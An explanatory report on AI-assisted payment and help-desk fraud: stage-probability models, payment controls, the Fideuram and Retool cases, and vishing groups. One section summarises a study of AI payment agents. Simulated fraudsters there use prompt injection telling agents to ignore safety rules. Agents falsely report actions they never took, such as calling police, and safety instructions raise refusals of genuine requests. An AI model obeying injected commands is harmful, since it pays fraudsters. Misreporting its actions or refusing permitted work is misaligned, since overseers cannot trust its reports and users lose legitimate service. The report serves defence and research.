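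## Estimating where an attack is most likely to fail

A company that wants to stop these frauds can delete public information, train its staff, buy a voice detector or tighten its payment rules. To choose between them, it needs rough estimates of how often attackers get through each stage and a way to calculate the number of losses from those estimates.

### Multiplying the stages

The chance that an attack ends in a loss is the product of the chances of success at each stage, counting at each stage only the attacks that got through the earlier ones. For an attack with stages A, B, C and D, the chance of a loss is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

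| Stage | Chance of success | Firms entering | Firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters find out who can pay and whom that person obeys | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Employee answers the message | 0.2 | 800 | 160 |
| Employee believes the call | 0.5 | 160 | 80 |
| Payment leaves the firm | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |

On average, the fraudsters get 8 payments from every 1,000 firms. If the firms tighten their payment rules and cut the last rate from 0.1 to 0.01, that falls to 0.8.

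Most of the attacks end at the message, where 640 of the 1,000 get no answer. The fraudsters lose almost nothing when this happens, and they can try another employee next week. They lose more when an attack fails at the payment, because by then they have spent time on a call and given the firm a bank account number that it can report. An attack that reaches the payment has a nine in ten chance of failing there, higher than at any earlier stage.

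A tenfold cut at any stage would reduce payments by the same amount. Cutting the message rate from 0.2 to 0.02, for example, would also leave 0.8 payments. But phishing training at the San Diego hospitals lowered failures by only 1.7 percentage points, far less than a tenfold cut, and deleting public facts rarely hides who works in accounts. A payment rule could plausibly achieve a tenfold cut, because the payment system can enforce it even when an employee fully believes the caller.

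Approaching 2,000 firms instead of 1,000 raises the number of payments from 8 to 16, even if the emails and voices are no better. Automation probably matters mainly because it lets gangs approach more firms. They could already write a plausible email and play a lawyer on the phone, but each approach took up somebody's time. If every firm adopted the stricter payment rules, fraudsters would have to approach 10,000 firms to collect the 8 payments they would otherwise get from 1,000.

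In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do a similar calculation for nine kinds of cyberattack, combining the number of attackers, each attacker's yearly attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They estimate that AI raises the expected harm in seven of the nine, and that no single factor dominates the increase. That is some reason to doubt that volume matters most, but only one of their scenarios involves BEC. They also had no benchmark for social engineering, so they inferred AI's effect from tests of hacking skill. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

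At the invented rates, a firm has a 0.8 per cent chance of a loss each time fraudsters approach it. If they approach it twelve times in a year, it has about a 9 per cent chance of losing money at least once (1 − 0.992¹²). With the stricter payment rules, that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

Errors in the rates also multiply. If each of the four rates could be half or double the figure in the table (but no higher than 1), the estimate could range from 0.5 to 80 payments. The number of approaches may be even harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues consulted nine cybersecurity experts, whose estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for chances of success. The chain is therefore better for comparing two defences than for forecasting losses.

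### When two checks amount to one

A firm can treat two checks that rely on the same source as independent, just as an employee can treat a fake email and a fake call from the same attacker as separate confirmation. If each of two checks misses one fraud in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if they are independent. In general, the share of frauds that gets past both checks is the share that gets past the first, multiplied by the share of those that also gets past the second.

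If the attacker supplies the contact for both checks, an accomplice who gets the fraud past one check by lying will get it past the other too. The second check then adds nothing, and the two together still miss one fraud in ten. The table shows the result for the 80 employees in the example who believed the call.

| Share of frauds past one check that also get past the other | Both checks miss | Payments per 1,000 firms |
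|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (independent) | 1% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 4 |
| All (attacker supplies both contacts) | 10% | 8 |

Checks can also depend on each other when the attacker supplies neither contact. Two employees may look up a supplier's number in the same record, which a fraudster had earlier persuaded a colleague to change. Two approvers may report to the executive whom the fraudster is impersonating. Murray and colleagues point out that an attacker's own steps depend on each other in a similar way, since a method that has worked once is more likely to work again.

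A firm can't tell how well two checks work together by testing each one separately. It has to take the test frauds that got past one check and count how many the other caught. An approver who spots nine out of ten odd requests when no one has vouched for them may spot far fewer when a trusted colleague says the chief executive has already confirmed them.

### Figures from complaints and from the New York case

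The FBI recorded 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025, or roughly one for every 240 of the six million or so American firms with employees. If every firm received one approach a year and the invented rates were right, about 48,000 would lose money, nearly twice the number of complaints. The rates could be too high, half the victims could have not reported the fraud, or many firms could have received no serious approach. The complaint data isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't include how many approaches failed.

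Companies often have reasons to keep quiet about a fraud, and Fideuram did so for seven months. A listed company may worry about its share price, and a manager about his job. The figures also contain smaller errors. The FBI assigns only one crime type to each complaint, so it may file a fraud that began with a phone call under phishing and spoofing. Some people also complain twice, although the FBI removes duplicate losses where it can.

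The figures for AI are weaker still. The FBI's annual report first included a section on AI in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so there is no earlier year for comparison. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2.2 per cent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud made up 71 per cent of those losses and BEC only 3 per cent.

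The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. The label misses victims who never suspected AI, but it can also include people who lost money in a fake AI trading scheme, even if the criminals used no AI. The 135 BEC complaints with the label are therefore neither a firm minimum nor a maximum for the number of frauds that used AI. Publicity could also raise the count without any change in the frauds, because employees who have read about the New York indictment may mention AI in complaints where they would once have left it out.

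The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, the alleged theft of roughly $129 million averages $12,900 to $64,500 per company targeted.

The success rate is harder to estimate because prosecutors itemised only six losses, which average $5.3 million. If the other losses were as large, about 24 companies paid, or 0.2 to 1.2 per cent of those approached. If the others averaged $1 million, about 103 paid, or 1 to 5 per cent. The invented 0.8 per cent falls within these estimates, but they vary too widely to confirm it.

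A group taking at least $12,900 per company could have paid for a good deal of research by hand, so saving a few dollars on each profile would hardly have mattered. But software that let the same people approach twice as many companies could have doubled the group's income, as long as the extra companies were as easy to deceive.

### Growth percentages from security companies

Security companies often report large percentage increases in phishing or deepfake attacks. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that industry reports may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand, and recommend combining several kinds of source. But they also quote a 311 per cent rise in phishing from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, which observed 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same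 quarter of 2025.

That works out at about 33 per cent a year, which sounds much less dramatic. The period begins more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so language models can't explain all of the rise. The figure includes only observed attacks, so better detection would raise it even if criminals did nothing new.

A growth figure also means little without its starting point. A company that caught two cloned voices one year and 22 the next can advertise growth of 1,000 per cent. If it doubled its number of customers in the meantime, it would have expected twice as many attacks anyway.

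Even an accurate count of attacks covers only the first stage of the fraud. Jackson and colleagues report that the FBI received 193,407 phishing and spoofing complaints in 2024, with losses of just over $70 million. In 2025, the FBI received slightly fewer complaints, 191,561, but losses roughly tripled to $216 million.

Vendors see attacks that nobody else records, so their reports can give early warning of a new technique. Before relying on a percentage, a company should ask what the vendor counted, how many customers the count covers, and whether either changed during the period.

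### Causes that affect several stages

A simple chain leaves out causes that affect several stages at once. For example, a fraudster who has broken into a mailbox can write a better email and also answer more questions on the phone. Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues propose using to estimate cyber risks from AI, can include such causes.

In a Bayesian network, each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether an employee opens an email. Each node has possible states, with probabilities that add up to 1. Arrows run from causes to effects, and the probabilities at each node depend on the states of the nodes that point to it. When someone learns the state of one node, software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

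In this example, which also uses invented figures, the fraudsters have got into a useful mailbox at one in five of the same 1,000 firms.

| | Hacked mailbox (20% of firms) | No hacked mailbox (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee answers the message | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Employee who answered believes the call | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The averages match the original chain, so the fraudsters still get 8 payments. But in the network, keeping the fraudsters out of every mailbox would cut both rates, to 0.1 and 0.2, and leave 1.6 payments. Someone using the simple chain might assume that mailbox security only makes the emails less convincing, and would expect 4 payments.

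Analysts can also use the network to infer a cause from its effect. Before the fraudsters make contact, the chance that they have a hacked mailbox is 20 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent once an employee has answered the message (0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2), and to 84 per cent once the employee has also believed the call (0.6 × 0.7 / 0.5). A firm that stops a fraud at the payment stage should therefore search its mailboxes and warn its suppliers, even though it lost no money.

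Jackson and colleagues' example network stops at whether an employee opens a malicious email, which it links to factors such as the quality of AI's writing and the strength of email filters. To extend it to a payment, a company would need to add nodes for the call, the call-back and the second approver. Jackson and colleagues also found no standard way to turn tests of AI models into probabilities. Where data is scarce, they would rely on experts' estimates, so a network's results can look more precise than they are.

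Networks used in practice often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. For example, an employee who refuses to pay but mentions who else can approve a transfer has helped the attacker's next attempt.

### Measuring the whole sequence

An analyst cannot simply take the success rates for a chain or network of attack steps from separate experiments. In Germany, 10 per cent of university staff clicked on a tailored email, and 52 per cent of the volunteers who took the ViKing system's calls gave away information. Multiplying these rates would not give the success rate of an email followed by a call, because the volunteers had not received an email first, and a call probably works better on people who have already believed a message.

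In the mailbox example, researchers who called the firms without sending a message first would find that 30 per cent of the calls succeeded (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). Putting 0.3 into the chain instead of 0.5 gives 4.8 payments, when the correct number is 8.

Jackson and colleagues describe attacks that blend email, text messages and voice calls as a likely and serious future risk, but give no test data on them. The New York group allegedly combined emails and calls as early as 2024. Neither the German study nor the ViKing experiment followed the same people from research to payment. A larger version of the call test described earlier could do this if it also randomly gave some employees a tailored message and others a generic one. If the call increased the attack's success more after a tailored message than after a generic one, that would be direct evidence that the stages strengthen each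 other.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 8 of 1,000 employees paid, the true rate could be from about 4 to 16 per 1,000. Testing only the last stage takes far fewer people. If the testers start with employees who already believe the request, and 8 of 80 pay, the true rate is probably between 5 and 19 per cent. A bank or trade association could reach 80 people by pooling results from several firms.

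## Setting payment rules that hold against a convincing caller

Payment rules have to work even when a careful employee is certain that the chief executive is on the phone. The six most important controls appear below, roughly in the order they apply to a request.

### Where an instruction may come from

Nobody should make a payment based only on a chat message or a call. The person who wants the payment enters it in the company's payment system under their own login, attaches the invoice or contract, and names whoever first asked for it. This stops an outsider who has only a phone number and a convincing voice, because he cannot log in. This process adds a few minutes to a genuine request.

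The rule fails when executives ignore it. If the finance director sends real payment requests by WhatsApp twice a month, a fake one will look normal. The rule also fails when a fraudster hijacks an executive's account or deceives an executive into entering the request.

Fraudsters usually cite secrecy as the reason to bypass payment rules. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* lists requests for confidentiality among its warning signs, but some of these requests are genuine, so a ban on them would not last. A company can instead name two or three people, such as its head of legal and its head of internal audit, whom staff may always consult about a confidential payment. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice produced with the National Crime Agency, says the confidence to ask "is this genuine?" can prevent a costly mistake. Few employees will have that confidence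 unless the chief executive has told them beforehand that they may ask.

### The call-back

Staff should next call the person back on a number already on file, even when the screen shows the right number, because the FBI (2025) advises against trusting caller ID. When bank details change, staff should also call the payee. In a leaflet for businesses, the FBI says never to make a payment change without verifying it with the intended recipient.

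A call-back works against a perfect voice clone because the employee no longer relies on the voice. If a company calls back on 100 payment requests a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls use about 17 hours of staff time. The delay is longer when the executive is on a flight.

The most common failure is checking a payment request by calling a phone number that came from the attacker. The attacker may supply the number directly, as at Scoular, or get a colleague to change it in a supplier's record. Payment staff should therefore take numbers from a list that they cannot edit, and should not rely on any number that changed in the past two weeks or so.

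Calling the right number can still fail if staff ask a yes-or-no question. An executive who hears "Did you ask for the transfer this morning?" may think of some other payment and say yes. It is safer to ask her to state the payee and the amount. If she doesn't pick up, the payment has to wait unless staff can confirm it with a deputy the company named in advance. Without a deputy, the pressure to make an exception falls on the most junior person involved.

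### Two approvers who each check

Requiring two people to approve a payment can stop a fraud that has deceived only one of them. The National Cyber Security Centre's 2024 guidance recommends limiting how many people can make large payments, according to Communicate magazine's *Cyber attacks rise, NCSC issues new guidance* (2024). Experts also advise requiring at least two approvals for changes to a supplier's payment details, according to the trade site TWinFM. Otherwise a fraudster can get the details changed and then receive the payment for an ordinary invoice.

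Companies usually require a second approval only for payments above a threshold. Connection Technologies, a British IT supplier, gives £5,000 or £10,000 as typical, while ScamVerify, which sells fraud checks, recommends two approvals for every wire transfer. The exact figure matters little for frauds like those in the New York indictment, where the smallest itemised loss was $2.7 million. The threshold should apply to each payee's daily total so that a fraudster can't avoid it by splitting the payment.

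The second approver often assumes that the first has called someone, and releases the money. To prevent this, the company can give the two approvers different calls to make. The first calls the person who asked for the payment, and the second calls the payee, or the outside lawyer through the law firm's switchboard. Each records the number called and the time before the system lets them approve the payment. Neither should report to the other or, where possible, to the requester.

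Requiring a second approver delays a payment by a few hours, or by a day if that person is away. If a company has only two approvers, they will soon start sharing passwords, so it probably needs four or five. A firm with one bookkeeper can use the owner or an outside accountant as the second approver.

### Waiting periods for new payees

A waiting period delays the first payment to a new account, or to an account whose details have just changed. The vendor ScamVerify's rule of thumb is 48 hours. Under a 2024 change to Britain's payment regulations, a bank can also hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

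A two-day hold on the first payment to each new supplier gives the real executive time to land and the employee time to talk to somebody, though it doesn't detect fraud. It also makes the fraudster push for an exception, which is a warning sign. The hold delays legitimate payments too, but it need not delay a genuine acquisition, because the lawyers usually know the account details well before completion and can start the hold early.

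Patient fraudsters, such as those who pose as a supplier's new accounts manager, can wait out the two days. The delay is also wasted unless someone uses it to check the payment. On the first day, the payment system should notify someone outside the transaction, such as an internal auditor, who should make their own call.

### Matching the account name

Many banks can check whether the name the payer typed belongs to the account number before they send a payment. The payer's bank sends both to the receiving bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or do not match. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the largest banks to introduce this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

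The check takes seconds and stops a payment meant for a known supplier from going to a stranger's account. It doesn't help if the fraudster gives the account holder's true name and explains it, for example by saying that the money must go through a holding company. Real suppliers also trade under names that differ from their registered ones, so staff see harmless mismatches and learn to click past them. The check may return no result for payments to countries outside these schemes.

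If the account holder's name doesn't match the company on the payment instruction, staff should return the payment to the call-back step. A match shows only that the account belongs to that company, so staff should still complete every other check.

### Limits that no executive can waive

The last control applies when the fraudster has deceived someone senior enough to order the payment, as happened with Fideuram's chairman. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports that Milan prosecutors are investigating two more cloned-voice frauds on banks. In one, a bank manager allegedly authorised about €24 million of transactions in May 2026. The prosecutors have not linked the three cases.

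A limit helps only if the person under pressure cannot lift it. The company can agree with its bank that a named person outside the executive's authority, such as the chair of the audit committee or an officer of the parent company, must approve payments to new accounts above a set daily total. Raising the limit should require the same person's approval and a waiting period.

Companies often set payment limits according to the size of their normal business, which can make the limits useless. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026) points out that nearly €100 million was ordinary for the kind of deal the fraudsters described, and well within the means of a bank managing €450 billion. A limit on the total paid to accounts the bank had never used before would have been much tighter. Such a limit may delay the rare deal that really is large, new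 and urgent by a day.

### A Fideuram-like request, step by step

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the fraud unfolded, citing a Milan court's seizure order. The article appeared on a minor site, but its amounts add up and roughly match il Giornale's figures for the money stopped in Portugal and China.

The WhatsApp message about a secret acquisition came from a number the chairman did not recognise. According to Il Post, the sender wrote that technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly. The chairman knew the real lawyer personally. After the call, the account details came in emails sent in the law firm's name.

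Williams describes a step that Reuters did not report. The head of finance also got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief executive, who told him to expect an urgent and confidential request from the chairman. When the request came, it seemed to confirm the message. Because the attackers had prepared both men, requiring both to approve the payment would probably not have stopped the fraud.

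Suppose the same request reaches a bank that has all six controls, and that the chairman believes every word of it.

| Control | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | Head of finance asks the chairman to enter the request and say who first asked for it | **Stops** if he enters "chief executive, by WhatsApp"; passes if he enters it as his own |
| Call-back | Staff ring the parent company's chief executive on the number on file | **Stops**; passes if they ring only the chairman |
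| Second approval | An approver outside the chairman's reporting line rings the lawyer through the firm's switchboard | **Stops**; passes if the approver relies on the head of finance |
| Waiting period | System holds the first payment for 48 hours | Delays the loss |
| Account-name check | Receiving banks compare the names with their records | Probably passes, if the instructions gave the companies' real names |
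| Limit on new payees | Parent company has to release anything above the daily total | **Stops**, even if the chairman insists |

The first control depends on the chairman being honest about where the request came from, and he may keep quiet because the caller has sworn him to secrecy. The call-back has a similar weakness, since staff who do not know about the chief executive's message have no reason to ring him. A rule requiring a call to the parent company about any acquisition payment, whoever asked for it, can cover this. The limit is the only control in the table that works even if everyone inside the bank believes the story, provided the person at the parent company checks the request independently.

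Fideuram sent eleven transfers in three days, the first on the day of the first message. Subtracting Williams's figures for the first and third days from the total leaves about €47.6 million for the second. On the third day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money warned Fideuram. A 48-hour hold would have kept all the money at Fideuram for two days, but the Portuguese bank would have had nothing to report, so someone at Fideuram would have had to detect the fraud in that time.

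The first transfer was €4.98 million. The published accounts don't show whether Fideuram had a limit at €5 million, but fraudsters may well guess that limits are set at round numbers. A €5 million limit on each payment would have let that transfer through, while the same limit on the running total to new accounts would have stopped the next transfer if it exceeded €20,000.

### Code words and personal questions

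The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word and ask for it when a call seems odd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns GenAI is Boosting Financial Fraud*. The Californian city of Roseville extends this advice to workplaces in *AI-powered scams*.

A code word suits a family better than a company, because a family has few members and rarely needs the word. In a company, everyone who might take the call has to know it, and someone is likely to write it down, perhaps in an email that an intruder can read. An employee who says the word to an impostor gives it away. Executives also forget it, and an assistant will be tempted to excuse a managing director who does. Once staff make that exception, an impostor can claim to have forgotten the word too.

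A code word is useful in an emergency that involves no money, or as a reason to hang up when the caller doesn't know it. Like the personal question at Ferrari, it cannot replace the call-back. An executive who can log in to the payment system and approve the request with a physical security key gives better proof than a code word or personal question, and nobody has to remember anything.

### When the attacker answers the call-back

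Ashraf predicts that attackers will answer call-backs with cloned voices, and he would test this by checking whether such cases make up a growing share of frauds after 2024. In the Hong Kong, Scoular and New York cases, the attackers supplied the meeting or the phone number, so they did not need to intercept a call.

Criminals have intercepted calls to genuine numbers. In 2022 the security company Kaspersky described Fakecalls, a malicious Android app that imitated South Korean banking apps. When a victim dialled the bank's real number, the app cut the connection, displayed a fake call screen and could connect the victim to the criminals. The criminals did not need a cloned voice, because few customers know what their bank's staff sound like. An attacker who intercepted a call to a chief executive would need one, and voice cloning is now cheap.

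An attacker can answer a call to a number on file only by diverting the line, taking over a handset or changing the company's directory. These methods take more work than a phone call and can leave traces, such as a new SIM card or an executive's phone suddenly going dead, so most attackers will probably choose a company that doesn't ring back. For the largest payments, staff can ring from an office line instead of their own mobile, and use two routes to the executive, such as a mobile number and the switchboard. They should not count a familiar voice on the call-back as evidence, because the check depends on the number they dialled.

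### Payments made by AI agents

Some companies and individuals now let AI agents pay on their behalf, so a fraudster can try to persuade the agent instead of an employee. Visa and Mastercard are both building services for such payments. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how eleven language models behave under that kind of persuasion.

The researchers built more than 30 simulated applications, including banks, shops, messaging services and work tools. With advice from anti-fraud specialists, they wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. In each task, another language model played a fraudster who could send the agent messages but could not change its settings. The fraudster posed as a relative or someone in authority, invented emergencies, and often began with a small request before asking for more. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or gave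 away sensitive information.

The tasks had four levels of difficulty. At the first two, the fraudster knew little and the agent could check the story with people who would deny it. At the third, the fraudster knew a lot and nobody responded to the agent's checks. At the fourth, accomplices responded and confirmed the lie, much as Ashraf predicts for call-backs.

He and colleagues also ran every task with prompt injection, in which the fraudster's messages included commands to the software, such as an order to ignore its safety rules. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and how many of the fraudster's checkable claims the agent checked, for some of the models.

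| Model | Chinese tasks | Chinese, with prompt injection | English tasks | Claims checked (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 31.6% |
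| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 9.9% |

Every model checked less than a third of the claims, even though half the tasks gave it a working way to do so. Fraud succeeded much more often at the third level, where checks went unanswered. Adding accomplices at the fourth level raised the success rate further for some models but not others. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the rate rose from 72.5 per cent at the first level to 94.9 per cent at the fourth. An agent that cannot reach anyone to confirm a payment needs the same rule as an employee, which is to hold the payment.

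Safety instructions nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese, but 45 per cent of attacks succeeded once the fraudster added prompt injection. The instructions also raised the model's refusals of genuine requests from 45 to 55 per cent. Most other models carried out more than 86 per cent of genuine requests, but fewer than 28 per cent after a check.

The agents also reported things they had not done. One wrote that it had already called the police, but the log contained no call. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 195 such statements across the 160 Chinese tasks, and GPT-6 produced 54. A payment system should therefore check for a record of the call-back and ignore an agent's statement that it made one.

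These failure rates are for agents working under almost no payment rules. The simulation left out multi-factor authentication and delayed payments, and it covered text only, so no agent faced a cloned voice. The tasks mostly concerned a person's private affairs, although attacks in the workplace tasks succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time in Chinese and 65.0 per cent in English. One model, GPT-5.4, played every fraudster, and a human criminal might do better or worse. Most of the models tested are also less capable than today's best.

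Training a model can help, but it does not stop every attack. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against simulated fraudsters that adapted as it improved, and the fraudsters' success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent. The trained model still completed 87.5 per cent of genuine requests, most of them after a check.

A company can let an agent prepare a payment and require two people to release it. If it wants the agent to pay small bills alone, the payment system should restrict the agent to existing payees and cap its daily total. A cap on each payment would miss the fraudsters who started with ¥50 and worked up to more than ¥3,000. The daily cap should be a sum the company can afford to lose. In the tasks that gave the agent its own spending allowance, 69.4 per cent of the losses came from that allowance.

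## Protecting password resets and account access

Payment rules don't cover callers who want a login instead of money. Some pose as a locked-out employee and ask the IT help desk to reset the account. Others pose as the help desk and ask an employee for a password. They can also use the account to gather material for a later payment fraud.

Most companies protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app. Many also use single sign-on, where one login opens email, files and customer records, so a fraudster who gets that login through one phone call can reach all of them.

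### The Retool breach of 2023

In August 2023, several employees of Retool, which makes a platform for building software, received text messages that appeared to come from a colleague in IT. The messages described an account problem that would affect their health insurance enrolment. Retool had recently announced a change to its login system, which made the story more plausible. Almost everyone ignored the texts, but one employee followed the link and logged in on a fake page.

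The attacker then phoned that employee, posing as IT staff. The attacker knew the office floor plan, the employee's co-workers and the company's internal processes. The employee grew suspicious but still gave out one more MFA code, which the attacker used to register a new device on the account. The employee's code app had copied its codes to a Google account that the attacker could now open, which also exposed the codes for Retool's other systems. The attacker took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry, before Retool cut off access and restored the accounts.

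Retool says the attacker deepfaked a real employee's voice but doesn't explain how it knows. LastPass, in its own case, had a voicemail to examine. Even if the Retool voice was a clone, the employee who took the call still became suspicious, and the text message and the attacker's inside knowledge may have mattered more than the voice.

### Scattered Spider and calls to the help desk

Researchers use the name Scattered Spider for a loose group of English-speaking criminals who steal data and demand ransoms. The July 2025 update to *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partners, describes the group's newer methods. The group first calls to learn what a help desk requires for a reset, then makes more calls to collect those details about a particular employee. Finally, it asks the help desk to reset that employee's password or move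 their MFA to another device. It also takes personal information from social media, leaked databases and commercial data services.

In July 2025, British police arrested four people over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) links the attacks to Scattered Spider. American prosecutors allege that the group's members carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and that victims paid at least $115 million, according to *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026).

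The advisory describes these methods without mentioning AI. A help-desk agent at a large company, or at a contractor that serves several companies, has probably never heard the real employee's voice, so a caller has little need to clone it.

### UNC6040 and the calls of 2026

UNC6040 is Google's label for a group that stole data from companies using Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records. *The Cost of a Call* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes how the callers pose as IT support and talk an employee into connecting an app to the company's Salesforce system. The app is often an altered copy of Salesforce's own tool for exporting data, and the attackers sometimes named it "My Ticket Portal" to match their story. Google found no case in which the group exploited a flaw in Salesforce. The group also stole business contact details from Google in June 2025. Some companies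 did not receive a ransom demand until months after the theft.

These calls became more frequent in 2026. In January The Hacker News (2026) reported that similar attacks were expanding, with callers collecting single sign-on passwords and MFA codes. In May Google described UNC6671, a separate group that then called itself BlackFile. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group hired people to phone employees, often on their personal mobiles, where company security software could not detect the calls. The callers said that staff had to update their MFA or move to passkeys, a newer way of signing in. A fake login page passed whatever the employee entered to the attackers, who immediately used it on the real site and then registered their own device.

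*The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google linked 18 Bitcoin wallets holding about $10.7 million to UNC6671. By August the campaign had targeted more than 200 firms, according to *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026). Many of those firms may have lost nothing, because a fake login site for a company only shows that the attackers planned to call it.

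IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) summarises findings from the security research team Unit 42, which also saw a sharp rise from about August. Healthcare overtook finance as the most targeted industry in September. Attackers sometimes returned weeks after a failed attempt, so a company that stops one call should keep its staff on alert for longer than a few days.

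The evidence for AI in these cases is thin.

| Case | Who took the call | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retool, 2023 | An employee | Alleged by the company, which published no supporting evidence |
| Scattered Spider, to 2025 | Help desks and employees | None mentioned by the FBI and CISA |
| UNC6040, 2025 | Employees | None mentioned by Google |
| UNC6671, 2026 | Employees | Google describes hired human callers |
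| Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, 2026 | A customer support agent | Police published the caller's real voice |

The Odido caller obtained data on more than six million people with one phone call and a phishing page. Whittaker (2026) writes in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI. Whittaker has heard from hacking groups directly, though they may not be candid about their methods. AI could still replace hired callers later, since automated systems like ViKing can make calls without a human caller.

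### What a stolen account adds to a payment fraud

UNC6671 claimed in its ransom notes to have taken tens of thousands of emails from executives' mailboxes, along with staff directories listing mobile numbers, job titles and reporting lines. An exposure audit looks for most of these facts on public pages, where they are incomplete. Criminals exaggerate in ransom notes, but Google saw the group download more than a million files from one victim. The group also sent its demands from hijacked company email and Microsoft Teams accounts. A payment request from one of those accounts would pass any check of the sender's address.

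None of these published accounts describes the same gangs later running a fake chief executive fraud; the gangs made their money by extortion. There is firmer evidence that stolen company data helps criminals choose other victims. According to Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, Tyler Buchanan, a British man tied to Scattered Spider, admitted using information from company intrusions to find and enter individuals' cryptocurrency accounts. A company that discovers a stolen account should assume the intruder has read its pending invoices, and warn its payment staff and suppliers.

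### Sign-in methods that cannot be read out

Passkeys and physical security keys, which use the FIDO2 standard, leave an employee no code to read to a caller or type into a fake page. When an employee registers one, it creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the login site. At each login, the site sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The device signs only for the web address where the employee registered it, so it produces no usable signature on a lookalike page.

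A hardware key would probably have stopped the Retool attack at the phone call, because there would have been no code to give. But it does not cover every route:

- If the account still accepts codes as a backup, the caller will ask for a code.
- If the help desk will register a new key for anyone with a good story, the attacker can get one.
- An employee who has already signed in can still approve a malicious app or share a screen. Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe callers who used screen sharing against dozens of American professional, legal and financial firms.
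- Attackers can steal the token that keeps a browser signed in, as one of the groups Unit 42 tracks did.

Allowing account access only from company-managed computers helps against a stolen token. Checking a login's location is a weaker defense because some attackers sign in through home internet connections, according to Markovic (2026) in *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*.

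Fraudsters can also use a move to passkeys as a pretext for calling staff, as UNC6671 did. Before the change, the company should tell everyone that IT will never phone them to set up a passkey. An employee who gets such a call should hang up and make the usual call-back to the help desk.

### Checking a caller who asks for a reset

The most detailed public rules for help desks come from Google's Mandiant. *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues, 2025) advises agents not to accept a date of birth, the last digits of a social security number or a supervisor's name as proof of identity. Instead, the agent starts a video call, asks the employee to hold a badge or photo ID next to their face, and compares the face and the ID with the company's records. For a high-risk change, the agent also calls the number on file or asks the employee's manager to confirm.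 The agent should presume that any request from someone marked as out of office is fraudulent.

Mandiant calls live video the most reliable method, but that seems too generous, because the fraudsters who targeted Arup used fake faces and prosecutors allege that the New York group did too. Where video is impossible, Mandiant accepts a selfie with an ID and a dated piece of paper, but image generators have made that weak evidence. The call-back can also fail, because Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to move an employee's number to a SIM card it controls.

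A manager's confirmation is stronger if the agent finds the manager in the company directory and the manager speaks to the employee before approving. A manager who just presses "approve" adds little. The best check is to have the employee collect a new key in person from someone who inspects their badge. Visitors need checking too, since TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* reports that people posing as IT technicians tried to enter offices to copy data.

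Agents should also log calls that fail or end early. If three agents each get a call in the same week asking what it takes to reset one person's account, each call looks harmless, but the three look suspicious together in one log. RH-ISAC's *Extortion in the Enterprise*, advice from an industry body for shops and hotels, recommends rules on what staff may reveal during a call. Those rules should cover what staff say about the reset procedure.

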